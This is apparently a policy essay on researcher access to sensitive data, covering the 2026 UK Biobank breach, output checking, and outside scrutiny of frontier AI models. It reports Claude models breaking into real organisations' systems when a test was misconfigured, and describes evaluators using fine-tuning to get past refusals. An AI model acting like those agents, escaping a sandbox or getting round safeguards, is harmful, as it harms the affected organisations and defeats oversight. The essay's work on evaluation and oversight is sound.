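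Nationality is harder to set aside for the most sensitive biological and cyber tests. For these, a programme could reasonably ask security officials whether a foreign government has unusual power over an applicant, for example because it pays her salary or her family still lives in that country. Officials should assess her individually rather than decide on her passport alone. They may rarely know enough about one researcher to be confident, and may refuse applicants when in doubt. If so, the programme should reserve this review for the few projects that need it.

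Evaluators of new models also need security checks to be quick. Programmes could set a limit of 20 working days for each check and vet people before they have a project, so that a team can start as soon as a new model appears. Approval to use one public machine could count for others in the same country for a year or two.

A refused applicant should get written reasons and an appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. If the reasons are secret, an independent reviewer with security clearance could read the file on the applicant's behalf. Developers should have no role in the vetting, even when they donate the computing time, because they could use a security objection to keep out a critic. The programme could also publish how many people it refuses each year, how long decisions take and how many appeals succeed.

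## What UK Biobank's data breach showed about controlling outputs

Vetting covers only one part of the Five Safes, the framework that the NAIRR Task Force also used in its plan. The Office for National Statistics published a first version with four "safes" in 2003, and the framework took its present form in the 2010s. The data holder considers the project, people, data, setting and outputs together, and can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. For example, very revealing records may be safe enough in a locked room without an internet connection, while a table of national averages can go on a public website and its readers need no vetting.

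UK Biobank describes its own arrangements in these terms. They changed in 2024, when an online platform replaced most downloads.

| Part | Question for the data holder | UK Biobank from 2012 | UK Biobank from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Approved health research in the public interest | The same |
| People | Can these researchers be trusted? | Vetting | Vetting and compulsory training |
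| Data | How much do the records reveal? | No names or other direct identifiers | The same |
| Settings | Where does the analysis happen? | The institution's own computers, under contract | UK Biobank's platform, with some exemptions |
| Outputs | What may leave? | Staff review publications | The same, with no check on exported files |

Two of the answers from 2012 depended on promises. The institution promised to keep its computers secure, and UK Biobank's staff reviewed the project's papers only after the records had been on those computers for months or years. UK Biobank says it worked this way because the software behind today's secure research environments was not available in 2012.

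UK Biobank took more care over the data themselves. It removes names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, withholds rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, and by default blurs the faces in brain scans. Researchers who ask where volunteers live normally get an area of about a square kilometre, or a much larger one in thinly populated places. Each volunteer is identified only by a code. UK Biobank's analysts can often use the codes in a stray file to tell which project received it, and this became useful in 2026.

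### From downloads to a platform

At first, UK Biobank gave each team only the data it needed for a question the team had specified in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, UK Biobank began letting teams take broader datasets and look for patterns in them. Applications from abroad, especially the United States, rose substantially.

UK Biobank then changed how it gave researchers access, because the data had grown too big to send. The genome sequences of all 500,000 volunteers take up petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). With £20 million from Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, UK Biobank hired an American software company to provide the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service hosted in the UK. Four companies that had helped pay for the sequencing got access in late 2020, and other researchers followed in September 2021. Nobody could download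 the full sequences, but researchers could still download most other data, including health records and questionnaires.

In 2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all its data. By the end of August, the platform's software marked every file supplied by UK Biobank as non-downloadable, in both new workspaces and thousands of existing ones. About 3,000 projects kept the copies they already had until their three-year contracts ran out. Researchers who work on body scans objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created exemptions, which about 200 institutions now hold.

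The block applied to UK Biobank's files but not to files that users made, because researchers have to take away the graphs and tables they want to publish. A user could therefore copy volunteers' records into a new table, alter it a little and download it as if it were a research result. Users were reminded in training that the contract forbade this, but the software did not stop them. The company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

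UK Biobank already knew about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England to keep GP records off the platform until it could check outputs, and in February 2026 it invited bids for an automated system to check them. It was slow to close the gap and left its other records exposed in the meantime.

### Records on public code sites

Researchers had already been leaking data by accident when they published their code. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder to GitHub, the largest public site for code, can upload the data in it too. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 volunteers. Rocher, who studies privacy at Oxford, later said in the Science Media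 Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that there had been hundreds of public leaks in the previous year. The two figures may count different things, since one notice can cover several files.

UK Biobank now scans the internet every day for misplaced data and penalises researchers who post them, even by accident. It says it suspended a major American university because a researcher there had been careless. These measures shorten the time a file stays online but cannot retrieve copies made before the takedown.

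People disagree about how much harm such a file can do. UK Biobank says it knows of no volunteer who has been identified without cooperating. Rocher and Morley point out that the Guardian picked out one volunteer's record using two easily known facts. The volunteer had agreed to the test, so UK Biobank's statement is still correct, but this consent did not make the record any easier to find.

A rough calculation shows why a birth month and the month of an operation can be enough to find a volunteer's record. If the volunteers' births fall evenly over 30 years, or 360 months, about 1,400 volunteers share any given birth month. Suppose one in 100 of them had a hip replacement in the past ten years. That leaves 14 people with operations spread over 120 months, an average of about 0.12 per month. Someone who knows a volunteer's birth month and the month of her operation would usually find only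 one matching record, and could then read the rest of her diagnoses. They would also have to know, or guess, that she had joined UK Biobank.

UK Biobank puts the known rate of unwanted identification at less than one in 500,000 over 14 years. This counts only cases it learned of, and a person who looks up a neighbour has no reason to report it. Its Oversight Committee, which investigated this year's breach, accepted that the field lacks hard evidence and wants a proper statistical study. The committee asked that the study consider what recent AI models can do, naming Anthropic's Claude and Mythos, since a program that can quickly search social media and match dates makes identifying people easier.

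### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April, UK Biobank received a tip-off about an advertisement on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found over 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most of the listings offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could already download for free. Three appeared to offer volunteers' records.

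The first listing advertised health records for all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank's staff posed as buyers and got screenshots from the seller, which they matched to a project at a Chinese hospital. They also traced the second listing from a screenshot. For the third, a contractor obtained a sample of the data. The hospitals linked to the first and third listings said that unregistered people had used registered colleagues' accounts, which was possible on the platform. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified the records and then exported them.

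Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, said that Alibaba did not believe anyone had bought the data. This is only partly reassuring, because Xianyu only carries advertisements, and sellers deliver data by other means, such as a shared online folder. A deal made in a private conversation might not appear in Alibaba's sales records. At least two people who approached sellers, UK Biobank's contractor and a researcher at one of the suspected hospitals, obtained volunteers' records. Both were investigating, but a real customer could presumably have done the same.

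The Oversight Committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers said and had little opportunity to check it. It did not know who the sellers were or who stood to gain. The platform's logs go back to mid-2024 and could show when an account exported a file. But they identify only the account, not who was using it, and UK Biobank warned that they might be incomplete.

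The inquiry was also not fully independent of UK Biobank. All five members already served on the charity's committees, and one chaired the committee that handles difficult access applications. The charity's top lawyer was both the inquiry's secretary and one of the seven executives it interviewed. An outside risk expert who sat in on the interviews said that without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about the sales. The Committee did criticise the charity for telling its board and volunteers too slowly, but an inquiry with no ties to UK Biobank would have been more credible on whether managers should have closed the gap earlier.

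### Copies that already exist

Closing the platform did not affect the copies that researchers had downloaded legitimately. Before August 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data for more than 4,000 projects. The roughly 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion are the most obvious concern. About 1,200 other projects were still under contract in April 2026, and the last of these contracts will end in April 2027.

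UK Biobank's contract lets it audit institutions, and the Committee wants it to start with those where the risk is highest. Fear of an audit can prompt people to delete files they had forgotten about, but UK Biobank can't check everyone. If 35 of the 700 institutions still had the data, a random audit of 50 would find two or three of them on average and miss more than 30. An auditor could also inspect an institution's main servers and overlook a portable drive in a desk.

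A data holder can enforce a contract only after someone has broken it. It has to learn of the breach, trace it to an institution and impose a penalty, and the copy may still be in circulation afterwards. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* notes that once data leave a controlled environment, people can duplicate and combine them in ways no one can monitor. A ban is much less of a threat to a temporary employee who will soon leave than to a hospital, particularly if UK Biobank depends on strangers to report sales of its data.

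Technical controls act before the data is copied, so they also work on careless people and on people who don't expect to be caught. However, a letter to *Nature*, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, cautions that remote analysis cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users. For example, a user could photograph her screen. At 50 records per photograph, she would need 10,000 photographs to copy one table of 500,000 people, compared with a single download. Remote analysis therefore makes a large theft much harder, but it does little to protect a single volunteer whose record someone is determined to see.

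### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April at the government's request, which stopped every analysis that was running. It emailed 28,582 researchers that day and said it expected to reopen in early May. The Committee's report, which the board accepted on 1 June, made nine recommendations. The board should hear of an incident within 24 hours, and the charity should be able to write to every volunteer on the same day. The report also recommended an outside review of the charity's systems, a review of how it grants access and a permanent security team. UK Biobank should recover old downloads and prevent new ones. It should also support research into re-identification, and the board should decide afresh how much risk it will accept.

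Collins later announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to run analyses but not download the results. UK Biobank would add a manual output check with limited capacity later in the year, then an automated one by early 2027. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the reopening date depended on outside experts approving the platform's security and on the public bodies that supply health records being satisfied with it. UK Biobank is also restricting uploads from untrusted sources.

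The platform did not reopen in September. Caixin reports that on 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies. By 26 November the University of Manchester was inviting users to discuss what they would be able to take off the platform, "with the dataset reopening". Some researchers may be back at work by now, but full service is still months away. Under the Committee's detailed timetable, developers are due to finish the automated checker between April and June 2027, slightly later than the date Collins gave.

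The delay has disrupted research. Researchers told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines and grants that were running out. If each of the 22,000 users lost only two weeks of work to the closure, the total would be more than 900 working years. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months, which helps a laboratory with secure funding more than a student whose scholarship ends this year. It has also paused new data releases, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 for the next one.

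An output check would probably have burdened researchers less than this if UK Biobank had introduced it in 2024, though that is easier to see now. At the time, UK Biobank was moving tens of thousands of people onto an unfamiliar platform, and having to wait for their results would have given them another reason to object.

### What an output check involves

An output checker opens each file a researcher wants to take away and looks for records of individuals. An ordinary table of 500,000 rows, one for each volunteer, is easy to spot. Summaries need more thought, because small counts can identify people. If a table lists one patient with a rare disease in a small town, her neighbours may know who she is. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to hide very small counts or round figures to at least the nearest five.

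Readers can sometimes work out a hidden number from the rest of a table. For example, if a table gives a total of 40 patients, shows 25 on one drug and 12 on another, and leaves the third group blank because it is too small, anyone can subtract to find that the third group had three people. To prevent this, UK Biobank asks researchers to leave hidden groups out of the total, which here would be 37. A checker may also have to compare a table with earlier ones from the same project, because two tables that are harmless on their own but differ by one patient can reveal something about that patient.

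UK Biobank estimates that it would need at least 80 full-time staff to check outputs by hand. At £50,000 each, they would cost £4 million a year. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, they would have just under six hours a year for each of 22,000 researchers, which is little time to check the work of someone who produces results every week. Scientists published about 5,000 papers from the data in one recent year, and most papers need many rounds of analysis.

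The charity's answer is software that sorts files before a person looks at them. UK Biobank's *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), an invitation to bidders, puts the cost of the decision-making part at £2 million for at least three years. One component uses fixed rules to score how much a file could reveal, then marks it green (passed), red (refused) or amber (uncertain). A second scores the researcher's credibility from her record on UK Biobank's systems, and that score determines how human reviewers handle amber files.

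The comparison with £4 million a year understates the cost of using the software, because UK Biobank is buying the file-transfer system separately and will still need staff to review amber files. If researchers submitted 100,000 files a year and 5 per cent were rated amber, staff would have 5,000 to review, or about 20 each working day, which a small team could manage. At 30 per cent it would be 120 a day, so the saving depends heavily on how often the software gives an uncertain result.

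Scoring researchers is the most questionable part of the plan, although it makes sense to check a new user more closely than one with ten years of clean exports. The unregistered people in the April case reportedly used other people's accounts, so an account-based score would have given them whatever trust the owners had earned. A researcher from a little-known institution could also wait longer than a famous one to export the same table. UK Biobank could reduce both problems by reviewing every file and using the score only to set the order of review.

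### The argument over wide access

*Trust without safeguards*, an article in the BMJ, calls UK Biobank an "outlier" among British data services. It argues that researchers are not experts in what a table might disclose, so well-run services have separated access to data from the release of results for more than two decades, while UK Biobank left both to the researcher. medConfidential's *Annex 4* says UK Biobank claims to run a secure research environment "seemingly without output checking". The group also complains that UK Biobank does not publish which projects have exemptions, and that no independent body has assessed whether it meets the Five Safes.

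UK Biobank's defenders point first to the research its data have made possible. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on its Access Committee, told the Science Media Centre that the data had contributed to advances in cancer, heart disease and dementia. Locking the data away would keep them safe but defeat their purpose, he argued, and the harm from restriction is easy to overlook because nobody sees the discoveries it delays.

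Danesh's point is a better reason to admit many researchers than to let them export files unchecked, and Danesh himself supports the Committee's recommendations. Researchers have never been able to download the full genome sequences but have kept using them, which is some evidence that they can work without downloads. Most of the 5,000 papers in a year also came out after the general move to the platform, but many must have used older downloads, so the number doesn't prove that the platform is as productive as downloading.

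Critics also argue that research will suffer if volunteers and patients stop trusting the people who hold their records, because there will be less data to study. Rocher and Morley recall that England abandoned a central database of GP records in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out of sharing. UK Biobank's volunteers have reacted much more mildly so far, but they chose to join a study, and patients whose records a health service collects automatically may be less forgiving.

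Louise Thomas, who researches medical imaging at the University of Westminster, said that developing new ways to measure organs from scans isn't feasible on the platform and that this work would stop without exemptions. Researchers doing it need the images themselves, and their models can take months to develop and run even with a GPU. More GPUs and better software on the platform would address part of her complaint. To address the rest, UK Biobank could inspect and approve a few outside computing centres, which would at least be easier to supervise than 200 separate institutions.

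### Sending the code to the data

OpenSAFELY, a British service for research on GP records, goes further than an output check. Researchers never browse the patients' records. They write their analysis code using made-up data with the same structure, then submit it to run on the real records inside the system that holds them. Staff check the resulting tables and graphs before releasing them. Rocher told the Science Media Centre that such environments are easier to trace and audit, and that UK Biobank's Committee should have gone this far.

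Someone who borrowed a colleague's OpenSAFELY account would have no table of patients to copy. She could write code that printed the records as if they were results, but a checker would see rows of individuals, and the code would remain as evidence. The design also protects against the accidental leaks on GitHub, because a researcher's folder contains only her code, the made-up data and approved results.

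The main drawbacks are delay and less flexibility. Real medical records contain many oddities, such as a blood pressure of 1,200 where someone typed an extra zero. A researcher who can see the rows spots this immediately. An OpenSAFELY user has to think of the possibility, write code to count impossible values and wait for the result. If a study takes ten rounds and each release takes two working days, the researcher waits 20 working days. The operator also has to pay skilled people to check outputs, as UK Biobank would, and to help users whose code works on the made-up data but fails on the real records.

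These drawbacks are tolerable for questions that a table can answer, such as whether patients on one drug have more strokes than patients on another. They are much more serious for Thomas's kind of research, where made-up scans may lack the feature she is trying to measure, and for exploratory work, where nobody knows in advance what to count. UK Biobank could sensibly use both designs. It could run routine studies the OpenSAFELY way and let fewer people see individual records, which they would do inside the platform with their outputs checked. Checkers would then have more time for the projects that could leak the most.

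### When the output is a trained model

AI complicates output checks because researchers may want to take away models trained on volunteers' records. UK Biobank's Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce those records, and it asked for an urgent review.

The risk depends on the type of model. A simple statistical formula with 20 coefficients is too small to hold the medical histories of 500,000 volunteers. A neural network with 10 million four-byte weights takes up 40 megabytes, the same as a table with 20 four-byte numbers for each volunteer. The network's size doesn't show that it has memorised such a table, and most of its weights probably encode general patterns. But a checker who opened the file would see only 10 million numbers, and a rule that flags files with one row per person would miss it.

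A checker could test the model instead of reading it. She could give it parts of volunteers' records, ask it to fill in the rest, and compare its accuracy on people in the training data with its accuracy on people the researcher had left out. If it did much better on the first group, it would probably have memorised something about them. Finding no large gap would be less informative, because someone else might extract memorised data with a better prompt.

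Differential privacy, one of the methods the Committee wants to investigate, offers a firmer guarantee. The researcher adds a measured amount of random noise during training, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without any one volunteer's data. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an outsider could learn very little about one person. At ε = 5 it is about 148, and the guarantee is weak. But the noise makes models less accurate, especially about rare diseases, because there are few patients to average over.

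A safety team would face the same difficulty if it trained a small model on real chatbot conversations to recognise harmful advice. Publishing the model would let others test the team's findings, but it might also reveal parts of the conversations. The cautious solution is to keep the trained model inside the secure environment and let approved researchers run it there. They could check the team's claims without receiving the weights, although they would have to pass the same vetting and wait in the same queue for their results.

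## Access to AI models and their usage data

A team with a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI still can't run Claude there. It can pay to query Claude like any other customer, but it has to ask Anthropic for any further access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often can only query models, and their access remains "dependent on developer discretion".

Researchers usually sort access into black-box (questions and answers only), grey-box, and white-box (a full view of the internals), but they disagree about what grey-box means. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of the network's internals and some ability to retrain it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the logs and instructions of a running system without seeing inside the model. Because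 the term is used inconsistently, it is clearer to describe access by what the researcher can do.

### What each level of access can answer

A researcher who can only send queries to a chatbot can test it for behaviours such as flattery, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. She can ask 1,000 factual questions, repeat each one with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer gets worse. She can then tell whether the habit exists and estimate roughly how common it is. Rare behaviour takes many more queries to find. If a chatbot flatters users once in 10,000 conversations, she needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

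If the developer also returns the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word, and the question has a one-word answer, a researcher can read off a probability of 0.0001 from a single query instead of estimating it from many. She can also distinguish a model that gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.98 from one at 0.51, which would probably start to favour a wrong answer under slightly more pressure. Probabilities help less with models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning changes from one attempt to the next.

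Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can show whether a remedy for flattery removed the habit or only hid it. If 50 flattering examples bring the habit back, while a similar model that never flattered needs 5,000 to acquire it, the remedy probably hid it. Evaluators also use fine-tuning to get past refusals, since a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on dangerous abilities. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights.

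The researcher can look for a cause if she has access to activations, the numbers the network computes while it works. She trains a small classifier to predict the correct answer from the activations. If the classifier succeeds even when the chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, the network probably contains the right answer and outputs the wrong one anyway, so teaching it more facts won't help. She can then alter the activations mid-answer and see whether the flattery stops.

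Full weights allow her to compare the model before and after the remedy, weight by weight, and find which parts of the network changed.

Even with the weights, she won't learn why the habit developed, but she might from training records. If the people who rated the model's practice answers preferred the flattering ones, the developer unintentionally taught it to flatter. Usage records would show how often users get flattering answers, and on which subjects. Neither kind of record comes with the weights. Conversely, a company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model may have complete logs of its customers' conversations but no access to the weights.

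### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

Researchers can use public machines to run all these experiments on an open-weight model, except those that need the developer's records. Some of the results matter in their own right, because anyone can download the model and misuse it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

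Researchers mainly interested in closed models need to know how far the open ones lag. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

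The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public scores may make open models look better than they are.

All of these estimates compare publicly available models, and developers' own staff often have stronger ones. The time research takes also adds to the lag. If a team picks an open model that is four months behind and publishes eight months later, its findings describe a model about a year behind the closed ones available by then.

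Methods are probably the findings that carry over best from open models to closed ones. If a way of detecting flattery from activations works on open models from four unrelated developers, it will probably work on a closed model of similar design, and that model's developer can easily check. Proof that a failure can happen is also useful, because developers of closed models then know what to look for.

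A refusal rate measured on an open model is poor evidence of a closed model's rate. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A reassuring result on an open model is equally weak evidence about a stronger closed model, which may have abilities the open model lacks.

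Open and closed models may also become less alike. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from users. A developer that releases its weights sees much less of how people use them. If users reward flattery, closed models could learn to flatter differently from open ones, and findings from studying flattery in Llama might not apply to closed models.

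A researcher can at least run the same queries on an open and a closed model. If both flatter users on the same questions and stop flattering under the same instructions, the behavior is more likely to have the same internal cause in each. This evidence is easy to gather, though far from proof, and reviewers could reasonably ask for it from any project that claims to study closed models through open ones.

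### Inspecting a large model from a laptop

A research group can't make much use of open weights without enough hardware to load them. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, too many to fit on two of Zenith's GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) loads such a model once and lets many researchers inspect it over the internet. Northeastern University leads NDIF with $9 million from NSF.

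*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains the design. The researcher writes a program on her own computer in PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks, with an extension called NNsight. Her program specifies which activations to record and which to change. NNsight converts these steps into an "intervention graph", a description of the operations and the points in the network where they apply, and sends it to NDIF. The server runs the model, performs each operation at the specified point, and returns the values she asked for.

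Sharing one loaded copy of a model saves a lot of hardware. Suppose a model fills eight GPUs, and 20 researchers each need it for an hour a day. If each kept a copy loaded, they would tie up 160 GPUs that were idle most of the time. A shared copy would need only eight GPUs and be busy for 20 hours a day.

NDIF hosts open-weight models, which have included Llama 3.1, and let selected teams study the 405-billion-parameter version in a pilot. The pilot is evidence that the design works at that scale, but it doesn't show how many groups would use it regularly. There is some reason to expect demand. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the machine-learning literature and found a growing gap in research on the internals of very large models, which they attribute partly to the cost and difficulty of hosting them.

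NDIF's users never receive the model weights, so a developer could run the same software on a model whose weights are not public. The developer would have to decide which activations outsiders may see and who may request them.

### Credits and government tests

For now, the easiest way to study a closed model is through paid or free queries. Developers donate credits through NAIRR, and several have given free tokens to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Tokens are the word fragments by which developers measure and charge for use. Credits cover many more short questions than long tasks. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, enough for 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. An agent working on a long software task might use 2 million tokens per attempt, so $1,000 would pay for 50 attempts.

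Credits normally give researchers only the access that ordinary customers get, under the same terms. The company's filters can mistake evaluators for attackers, because both try to provoke harmful answers. Evaluators should therefore get written permission before they start, or they may lose their account partway through a study.

Governments get deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests of unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers have more reason to trust a state agency with an unreleased model, because the agency can give its staff security clearances and protect its systems. But outside researchers can't apply for this access as they could for GPU-hours, and they learn only what the agency publishes. AISI could bring in outside researchers for particular tests if the developers agreed.

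Anyone who tests capable agents also needs to isolate them from outside networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests, all built by one evaluation partner, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A public computing centre that hosted such work would have to block outgoing connections itself and check the block before the model starts, regardless of the model's instructions.

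Outside scrutiny helped reveal one of these incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access. It found that group in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the group contained the fourth incident.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, each time by invitation. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

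The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version lowered the reviewers' opinion of its monitoring, so someone who read only that version would have come away too reassured.

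METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, who worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

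METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought it plausible in the private version that the overall factor did exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but the company's safety policy attached consequences to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's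 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An outside scientist who doubts the 80 per cent figure can therefore learn what kinds of evidence are missing, but can't evaluate that evidence.

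Anthropic's reason has some merit. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help its competitors do the same, and people who worry about fast AI progress should not want that either. The reason is also convenient, because a company could give it for almost anything it wanted to keep private.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had set out a stricter standard in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own views, so that they have to trust the evaluator not to lie but don't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Otherwise, she points out, they can't tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but the November assessment fell well short of her standard because of what Anthropic removed.

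Newer terms may improve matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, announces "employee-like access" for a METR team, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts at six people. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, so it is hard to know how much of the missing evidence would have stayed unredacted under the new terms.

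Some critics think better terms won't be enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

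METR's published work partly answers the concern that reviewers may be afraid to criticize the company that hosts them. In May, METR (2026) said that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report was inadequate to support the report's conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. A reviewer afraid of its host would probably not have mentioned the survey. But Anthropic still has the authority to decide whether METR comes back.

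METR controlled the questions, methods and conclusions of the November assessment, but Anthropic controlled part of what METR could publish, so the work was only partly independent. Anthropic also chose who could do the assessment, and a university group with a better idea for measuring the same acceleration had no way to apply.

### A secure environment for weights and conversations

A permanent secure research environment with published admission rules would let such a group apply. The health services offer a model, but someone would have to hold the files.

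The developer is the safest holder of the weights, because no second copy has to exist. Researchers would send in their code, as OpenSAFELY's users do, and software like NDIF's would run it on the developer's machines. An independent body would approve the projects and check the outputs. But the developer could watch every experiment, or secretly substitute a better-behaved model. An auditor could check for substitution by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights in the research environment and comparing it with that of the model customers use.

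A government laboratory could keep experiments private from the developer, but it would have to guard a copy of the model's weights that hostile states would want to steal. A small charity would find this even harder. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted its systems twice this year. In March someone stole a key and used a substantial amount of METR's credits for public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive. An organisation known to hold a leading model's weights would face far more capable attackers.

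A health service or statistics office could hold a sample of conversations from a developer's usage records, and the developer would not see what researchers did with the sample.

Checking outputs is easier for weights than for health records in one respect, because weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is 2 terabytes. If each project could take out 100 megabytes a day, a thief working through one project would need 20,000 days, or almost 55 years, to remove a full copy. Fifty projects working together could do it in 400 days, so the environment would also need a limit on its total output.

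The same limit would change how honest researchers work. In a network with 100 layers of 10,000 activations each, recording every activation for one token produces a million numbers, or 2 megabytes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 2 gigabytes, which is 20 days' allowance. Researchers would have to finish the analysis inside the environment and take out graphs, accuracy scores and short tables.

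A checker would still have to inspect the files' contents. Raw activations reveal the number and width of a network's layers, which are part of the design that Anthropic may redact. Anyone with enough example inputs and outputs from a linear layer can calculate its weights, but the size limit would help prevent this because they would have to export about as many numbers as the layer contains. A paragraph of text that reliably defeats the model's safeguards could still pass under the limit, since it is only a few hundred bytes long, and only a specialist would recognise it as dangerous.

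For conversations, a checker would look for individual records and small counts, as at UK Biobank. The text itself is the bigger problem, because chatbot logs are almost entirely free text, in which people mention their employers, illnesses and marriages. UK Biobank withholds even doctors' free-text notes. Most researchers should probably never read these logs. Software inside the environment could sort the conversations so that only totals leave.

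Anthropic used a similar method on its own test and training transcripts after it found the fourth break-in. A first scan checked roughly 481 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2 per cent. Errors would matter more with real users' conversations. If one health conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, and the software catches all of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, about ten in every eleven flagged conversations are false alarms. A few vetted people would have to read a sample to correct the total.

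Developers might refuse access because they would worry about theft and about rivals learning how their models work, and because their engineers would have to spend time supporting outsiders. They have also made promises to their users, who did not volunteer for a study. A developer could ask users to donate their conversations, but people who agree may use the product differently from those who don't.

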